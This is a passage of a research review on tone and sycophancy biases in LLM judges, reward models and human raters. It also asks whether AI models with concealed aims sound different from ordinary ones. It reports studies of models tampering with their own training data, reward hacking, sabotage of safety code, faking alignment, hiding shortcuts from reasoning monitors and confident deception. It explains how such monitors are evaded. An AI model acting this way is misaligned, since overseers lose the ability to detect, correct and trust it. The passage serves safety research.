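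Each of the 150 maths and science questions came with two correct answers, one of which was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote both answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. An angry version began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judges compared an emotional version of one answer with the original of the other. Their instructions listed criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, but not tone. The table shows how often the median judge of each kind changed its verdict when the better answer was the emotional one.

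| Tone of the better answer | LLM judges of 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 44% | 33% |
| Sad | 75% | 69% |
| Angry | 80% | 62% |
| Fearful | 76% | 73% |

After the better answer was rewritten, the median 2026 LLM judge chose it 30% of the time across the four tones, down from 97%. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped from 94% to 18%. Making the worse answer emotional changed almost nothing. The worse answer had plenty of room to gain, so cheerfulness doesn't seem to have made judges favor it.

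The rewrites may have changed clarity as well as tone. The two answers differed mainly in clarity, so a rewrite that made the better one harder to follow could justify a different verdict. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which would fit this explanation. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only rewrites with the same clarity could show how much of the effect is due to tone. The gap between cheerful and angry answers suggests that hostility counts especially heavily against an answer, but angry rewrites may also be less clear than cheerful ones.

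Newer LLM judges are still swayed by emotional tone, though they have nearly stopped favouring an answer because of its position. Swapping the two answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 judges. For emotional tone, the figures were 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o and between 29 and 38 for the 2026 judges.

These results don't contradict the preference for sycophancy that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in LLM judges. An excited answer to a maths problem is odd, while one that supports the user's opinion about modern art may seem considerate. The two studies also used different generations of judge models. If both results hold more widely, a strategic adversary would do best to sound calm and agreeable, like the sender of the gift-card email. Neither study tested this directly, because the judges were comparing the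 quality of answers, not looking for harmful ones.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

If a reward model has learned to favour a feature that merely accompanies good answers, developers can add training examples in which the feature accompanies bad ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen one unchanged. They then further trained the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

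| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

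The method clearly worked for jargon and vagueness, and the reward models' scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. For sycophancy, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did before the method was applied.

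A rule that always ranks agreeable answers lower is also too crude, because sometimes the user is right and a good answer agrees. To learn when to reward agreement, a reward model would need pairs of answers in which agreement is correct as well as pairs in which it is wrong.

### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training, without changing its weights. Inside the model, a long list of numbers, h, represents each answer just before the final score. The researchers average these lists over answers that have a feature, such as extra length, and over similar answers that don't. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents the feature. They then subtract the part of h that lies along it:

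h_new = h − (p · h) p

Suppose h has only two numbers, accuracy and then length, and an answer has h = (2, 1). If p = (0, 1), the correction gives (2, 0), which removes length and leaves accuracy unchanged. But if the feature's direction also includes some accuracy, say p = (0.6, 0.8), then p · h = 2 and the correction gives (0.8, −0.6), so the answer loses more than half of its credit for accuracy.

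The method reduced biases related to length and expressed uncertainty and, for some models, to an answer's position. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, when the researchers applied all three corrections together. For sycophancy, the method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that user agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward model, as in the second case above. They didn't try the method on warmth, so it's unclear whether warmth is as hard to separate.

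### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a repair that works on the reward model can fail once developers use it for training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. The heaviest penalty shortened the average answer as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

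This probably happened because hedges and qualifications take up space. Reward models already score confident answers higher, as Fein and colleagues found, so cutting the hedges both reduced the penalty and raised the score. The researchers use the term "reward bias substitution" for this shift in optimisation from a feature that developers have corrected to another that the reward model also rewards.

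The same could happen with agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A penalty on length might therefore favour endorsement, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment. The researchers did not try to correct a preference for warmth, so we don't know what would replace it.

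Developers can't rule out substitution by testing the repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases in which every statistic on the test set is identical and only the model to be trained differs. After training, the four cases turn out to be a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution and an overcorrection. The test can't distinguish them even if it includes the true quality of every answer, because training leads each model to produce a different mix of answers from the one in the test set.

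They advise training a model with the repaired reward, or at least using the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measuring other features as well as the corrected one. They suggest using two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published repairs, including the method of Fein and colleagues, and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

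### Models that influence their own training data

All of these biases arose without an adversary, but an adversary could exploit the way reward models learn. The answers labellers compare usually come from the model that developers are about to train. If its good answers also promote a hidden aim, labellers will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the aim too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a model in *Alignment Tampering*.

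The researchers used mentioning the word "AI" as a harmless stand-in for the aim. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you": good answers that mentioned AI and poor answers that didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

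Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points (5.84 against 5.23). A reward model that scored answers only on the keyword would have needed a bonus of ln(41.21/0.12), or about 5.8 points, to fit those pairs. This one apparently attributed most of the difference to quality, but the remaining keyword bonus was enough to reverse GPT-4.1's preference.

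When Hahm and colleagues trained the original model on these preferences, the share of its answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. The answers also got better according to GPT-4.1, so a developer who monitored only quality would have seen a successful training run. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with nine more worrying aims, including sexist propaganda, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation. This time they had the reward model pick the best of up to 16 answers instead of training the model further, and all nine aims became more common among the chosen answers.

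Selection favored the aim only when it was linked to quality. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, selecting the best of 16 answers didn't make the keyword more common. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, its frequency still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%.

An unbiased reward model didn't prevent the problem. Four independent reward models preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar, but they still selected answers with it because those were the better answers available. The biased data also affected two models that had no link between the keyword and quality. After training with reward models fitted to the tampered pairs, the rate at which they mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

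Existing fixes that reduced the bias also limited the improvement in answer quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the keyword's frequency to 59% and 67%, but the trained models' answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the frequency reached 100%, and the answers won more than 90% of the time. Collecting new comparisons after each round of training suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly.

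Hahm and colleagues didn't test tone, but the same mechanism could work with it. If labellers favour warm answers, a model that was warm only when promoting its aim could get the aim rewarded along with the warmth. The reward model would not need to score warm answers higher beforehand, because it would learn to do so from the labellers' choices.

The researchers also looked for signs of tampering in the model's answers. When they sampled 512 answers to a prompt, the tampered model's answers often formed two distinct groups, one with high rewards and one with low rewards. Checking for this split helped identify prompts that contained the trigger, with an AUC of 0.74, but it also flagged 56% of the prompts that didn't.

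The experiment shows that exploitation is possible, but Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the keyword themselves. The exploitation did not require the model to plan or to be aware that it was in training. The researchers leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

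## How far does tone sway human raters?

People who compare AI answers tend to choose cheerful ones over neutral ones, but they may be responding to the content more than the tone. When researchers varied warmth and agreement separately, agreement raised people's ratings and warmth had little effect. Developers can't easily separate the two, because models trained to sound warmer also agree more often with users who are wrong. Reward models also learn these preferences from raters' choices.

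### Cheerful answers in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies use to evaluate and advertise their models. In April 2025 Arena, the organisation that runs the site, analysed how tone affects the votes. It used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of the chatbot's answers in each conversation on five levels, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (such as excited or very cheerful). Arena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how pleasant the subject was.

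The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that developers use to train reward models. Each AI model has a strength, β, and its chance of winning a vote depends on the difference between the two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style:

P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γz)

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature of style, and γ is how much voters reward that feature, whichever model wrote the answer. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a much larger z for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than for answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes. Arena's later analysis added terms for tone and the number of emoji.

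Suppose a cheerful model beats a neutral one in 64% of votes. Without the style term, the formula puts the cheerful model ahead by ln(64/36), or 0.58. If, in the other votes, any model gains 0.58 when its answer is the cheerful one, the regression attributes the whole lead to tone and ranks the two models equally. This works only because each model's tone varies from one answer to the next. If one model were always cheerful and the rest always neutral, we couldn't tell from the votes whether people liked its tone or its content.

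After Arena controlled for style, tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Arena also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask for abuse, with prompts like "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that provides it. These voters want an answer that suits the request, which could also explain part of the advantage of cheerful answers, since a neutral birthday message would be a poor one.

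Arena warns that its data are observational and that positive answers may also be better answers. The 64% and 78% are raw win rates for each pair of tones, so they may partly reflect which models tend to be cheerful. The regression controls for each model's overall strength, but not for whether the same model sounds more cheerful when it has a good answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with length, which was by far the most important feature in their analysis, and propose randomised trials to solve it.

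### Preferring agreement to a correct answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first systematic evidence that people and reward models sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The effects were modest, with no feature changing the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

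The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and generated two kinds of answer to a user who believed them. One corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed as convincingly as possible, and was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd-workers compared each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, that model scored the sycophantic answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

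The crowd-workers didn't hold these misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic answers didn't flatter them. They made mistakes because the answers argued persuasively for false claims that the workers couldn't check. This part of the study is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about tone.

Agreement is also often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three collections of human choices. Anthropic's crowd-workers played the user and chose the more helpful answer, Chatbot Arena's visitors voted on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and whether the user's claim was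 valid. In a check on 299 answers, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

| | Anthropic's crowd-workers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less" | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
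| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% of the time in the third. Part of this preference is reasonable, because it also appears when the user's claim is valid. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the results depend partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. A developer could therefore reduce the pressure towards sycophancy by changing how it collects ratings.

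### Varying tone and agreement separately

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the one that comes closest to isolating tone, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Half of the replies of each kind had a warm, human-like style, and half had a neutral, machine-like one.

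Participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The warm style had no significant effect of its own on any of these ratings. Endorsement seemed to raise people's belief in the AI's integrity less when the style was warm, but this result was barely significant. The margin of error on the 0.64 was about a third of a point either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of tone.

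Agreement also influenced people in a more realistic setting. In another of the experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 0.46 points higher, considered themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

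Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied the opposite case, an AI that is less agreeable than usual. They compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4 mini, which had no special instructions, with two versions instructed to be sycophantic and an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. In a test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

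Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.5 points lower for trust. Both differences were statistically significant. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite sycophantic.

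Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and agreement together, so we can't tell from the ratings which change people disliked. Participants gave lower ratings to a version that was more accurate elsewhere, but they weren't choosing falsehoods over facts, because the policy questions had no correct answers.

Open flattery can lower ratings too. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged five levels of reply to personal and workplace conflicts, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell for the two most sycophantic levels. Participants could also tell supportive replies from excessive ones.

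### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

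Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares the results. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

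In this case, the experts' reaction to tone was a useful warning. The model was not trying to hide its sycophancy, so the change in its behaviour also showed in its style. A model that endorsed bad ideas in the same tone as before might not have worried the testers. OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval misled the company, but it gives no figures for how strongly users preferred the update.

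### Models trained to sound warmer

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the style. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while preserving their content. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

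The warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. When the user's message included a false belief, the difference was 11 points. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce such beliefs. In the paper's illustration, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Expressions of sadness also widened the accuracy gap on ordinary questions, to 11.9 points.

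Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Training might have damaged the models in general. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and might have left out useful information. After the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models' error rate was still 7.0 points higher.
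- Any retraining on new answers might have caused errors. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the test, the error rate changed by anything from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

Instructing three of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Together, these checks make it likely that warmth training caused the errors.

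The results don't show that friendly words alone were responsible. The researchers defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also learn to validate their claims. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways too.

This may explain how tone can matter even though Cheng and colleagues found it had little direct effect on ratings. In their experiment, a reply could be warm and still criticise the participant. But training a model for warmth may also make it agree with users more, and people reward agreement. The warmer versions of these five models were less accurate, so users who took warmth as a sign of reliability would have been wrong.

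### More convincing without being more correct

Raters can also approve wrong answers that aren't especially friendly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences, to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then had people judge the results.

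For the stories, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how training the model changed their verdicts. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

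| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model based on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

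Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators were at least as careful as before. They used the full three minutes for the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues attribute the evaluators' mistakes to these features, not to tone.

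*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with this training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

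Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model, with the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or other details as well. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two cases.

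Wen and colleagues argue, in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in training and that people with limited time can't check long articles either. The evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after training, but the critique makes the experiment much weaker evidence that ordinary training, with enough information to reward correct answers, would have the same effect.

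### When is preferring warmth a mistake?

Warmth is valuable in itself. Someone grieving may need comfort more than information, and a rater asked which answer they would rather receive has good reason to give credit for kindness. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have knowingly chosen it for making them feel understood rather than for its advice.

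The 64% win rate in Chatbot Arena measures what raters preferred, not how often they were wrong. The error is treating a preference for warmth or agreement as evidence of honesty or accuracy. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did this when they called an AI "objective" for echoing their own views. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts.

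Asking raters about quality and trust separately may not prevent the confusion, because agreement raised both ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Warning people may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Tests with known answers, like those Naveed and Fain used, measure accuracy without relying on anyone's approval.

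A developer does not have to make a model cold to make it accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, though they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

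## Does an AI model with a concealed aim sound different?

An AI model with a concealed aim sometimes sounds hostile, but it can also sound just like a harmless one. One model trained on insecure code gave openly hostile or harmful answers to a fifth of the questions in a test. Another model, secretly instructed to want to hurt the user, gave answers that an LLM judge couldn't distinguish from ordinary ones, although a statistical comparison could. Other models show their aim only in certain tasks, or only in the reasoning they write before an answer.

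*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls a system's output deceptive if it misleads someone into acting in a way that benefits the system. By this definition, a model can conceal an aim without having anything like a mind or a person's intentions. The definition depends on a message's effect, so a deceptive message can have any tone.

### Hostility that shows in the answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the researchers selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

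In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) describes one explanation, the persona selection model. A language model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and later training selects one to be the assistant. Examples of an assistant that secretly supplies flawed code are evidence that the assistant is a character who would also harm people in other ways. One of Betley and colleagues' controls fits this explanation. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the code did not make the model hostile.

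A monitor that reads tone would do well against this model. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being hostile, ten answers to such questions would include at least one hostile one 89% of the time. Training had not rewarded the model for hiding its hostility, so it resembled a naive adversary. But it also wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on programming requests like those it had trained on, and tone doesn't reveal a security flaw. The model's hostility in conversation was a good reason to distrust it, but checking each output for hostility would have missed most of the harm.

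Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when the request contained a particular marker and secure code otherwise. About half of these models' answers to the selected questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker would need at least about 700 answers to have an even chance of seeing a misaligned one.

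### Ordinary in conversation, misaligned at work

The models that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied at Anthropic also came to behave differently depending on the setting, though nobody had planted a marker in them. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* is about reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass.

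The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned. In one example, the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful, so a monitor that read only the answer would have seen no sign of the real goal.

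The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, using human preferences about answers to chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, which involve taking actions such as editing files. Safety training on a wider range of tasks worked better. A developer who judged the chat-based training by how the model sounded in conversation would have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the misalignment.

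The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often released models sabotage code. The result does show that a model's conversation can improve more than its other work does.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how training could produce this split. In Baum's analysis, an agent gains reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose success earns 1 point and getting caught loses 2. The agent succeeds 50% of the time if it obeys the rules and 90% if it breaks them, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. Obeying the rules earns an average of 0.5 points, while breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so training favours breaking them.

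Baum adds that an agent that can tell safety training from task training can learn to obey the rules only during safety training. It may then discuss safety rules sensibly when asked and still ignore them on a mission. If the monitor in the example reacted to hostile wording, the agent could also do better by sounding ordinary, because it would get caught less often.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

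Since an aim can show in a model's reasoning when it doesn't show in the answer, a monitor can gain a lot by reading the reasoning too. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. The older GPT-4o could monitor the more capable o3-mini in this way. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the written reasoning.)

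Developers might then be tempted to penalise bad reasoning during training. Google analysed an existing small training run, outside any production model, to estimate how training affects the written reasoning itself (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

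A monitor that flagged every openly discussed shortcut and no silent ones would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that accompany them did, then for every 11 shortcuts the monitor missed at the start, it would have missed about 46 at the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought that shortcuts had become much rarer.

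In a comparable run where graders could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused these mentions to fall in the first run.

Google measured vocabulary, not tone, but penalising a hostile tone would create a similar incentive. A model could avoid the penalty by giving up the harmful behaviour or by describing it in neutral language, and changing the language may be easier to learn. Some models can already control their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this better than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

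### False answers that sound confident

A reader who can't see the reasoning might look for signs of doubt in the answer itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied how confident models are when they deceive. The researchers gave open models scenarios with conflicting incentives, such as outside pressure to mislead someone, but did not tell them to lie. On one set of 300 scenarios, a language model that read the reasoning and the answers classified 47% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 57% of GLM-4.7-Flash's as deceptive.

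The models also reported two kinds of confidence in each answer. "Belief" was how likely they considered the answer to be true, and "commitment" was how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When the models deceived, they often reported more commitment than belief. Commitment is closer to what a reader perceives as a confident tone. When people compared two deceptive answers, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

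Instructing the model to be persuasive also easily raised its commitment, but changed its reported belief less. Low reported belief was therefore the better warning sign. It identified deceptive answers with an AUC of up to 0.99 when the researchers had told the model to give false answers, and up to 0.89 when they had not.

A monitor can get this information by asking the model directly, without judging how its answer sounds. But this works only if the model reports its belief honestly, and a strategic adversary might not. The method was also weaker for some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a harmless trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of those models reported high belief in their false answers.

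### A secret wish to harm the user

Amram removed almost every visible sign of the aim. He gave Olmo 3, a small open model, a hidden instruction that it had "a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user" but no opportunity to act on it, so it should be helpful, harmless and honest. This model and an ordinary copy each answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives $20 too much change. They answered each dilemma four times, in two or three sentences.

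Amram then tried to remove anything suspicious from the answers. A keyword filter deleted answers with words such as "harm", "secret" and "revenge". Another copy of Olmo rejected any answer that was harmful or had an unusual tone, such as coldness or sarcasm. By Amram's counts, the filters removed 12.2% of the answers from the model with the secret wish and 13.2% of those from the ordinary model. Rejection therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 as a warning sign, so it did not help identify the model with the harmful wish.

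Hidden instructions can sometimes change a model's style. Amram told another copy of Olmo to express a love of owls in its answers. Even after the keyword filter removed every answer that mentioned animals, 56% of this model's answers used the word "I", compared with 4% of the ordinary model's. This copy may differ from the earlier one because Amram told it to show its feelings, whereas the earlier one was told to hide them.

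Next, Amram had two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Olmo itself, try to identify the model with the secret wish. Each judge saw one dilemma and answer at a time, together with the hidden instructions that might have produced it, and Amram added up its scores over 30 answers. GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Olmo's was 0.36, so it tended to suspect the wrong model. This could be chance, because when Amram shuffled the labels to check another method's scores, AUCs for 30 answers usually fell between about 0.35 and 0.65.

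GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a current judge might do better. A judge given all 30 answers together might also detect patterns that don't show in single answers. Still, both judges had the exact instruction they were looking for, which a real monitor usually would not have.

### Comparing likelihoods under a base model

Amram's own method did much better, with an AUC of 0.94. It uses a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The method measures how well the base model predicts an answer after each of two descriptions of the assistant.

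The base model receives a transcript that begins with a description, followed by the user's question, q, and the assistant's answer, x. Description A states that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user but has no opportunity and so acts helpful. Description B states only that the assistant reads each message and replies. If h_A(q) and h_B(q) stand for the question preceded by each description, the score for an answer is:

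Λ(x) = log P(x | h_A(q)) − log P(x | h_B(q))

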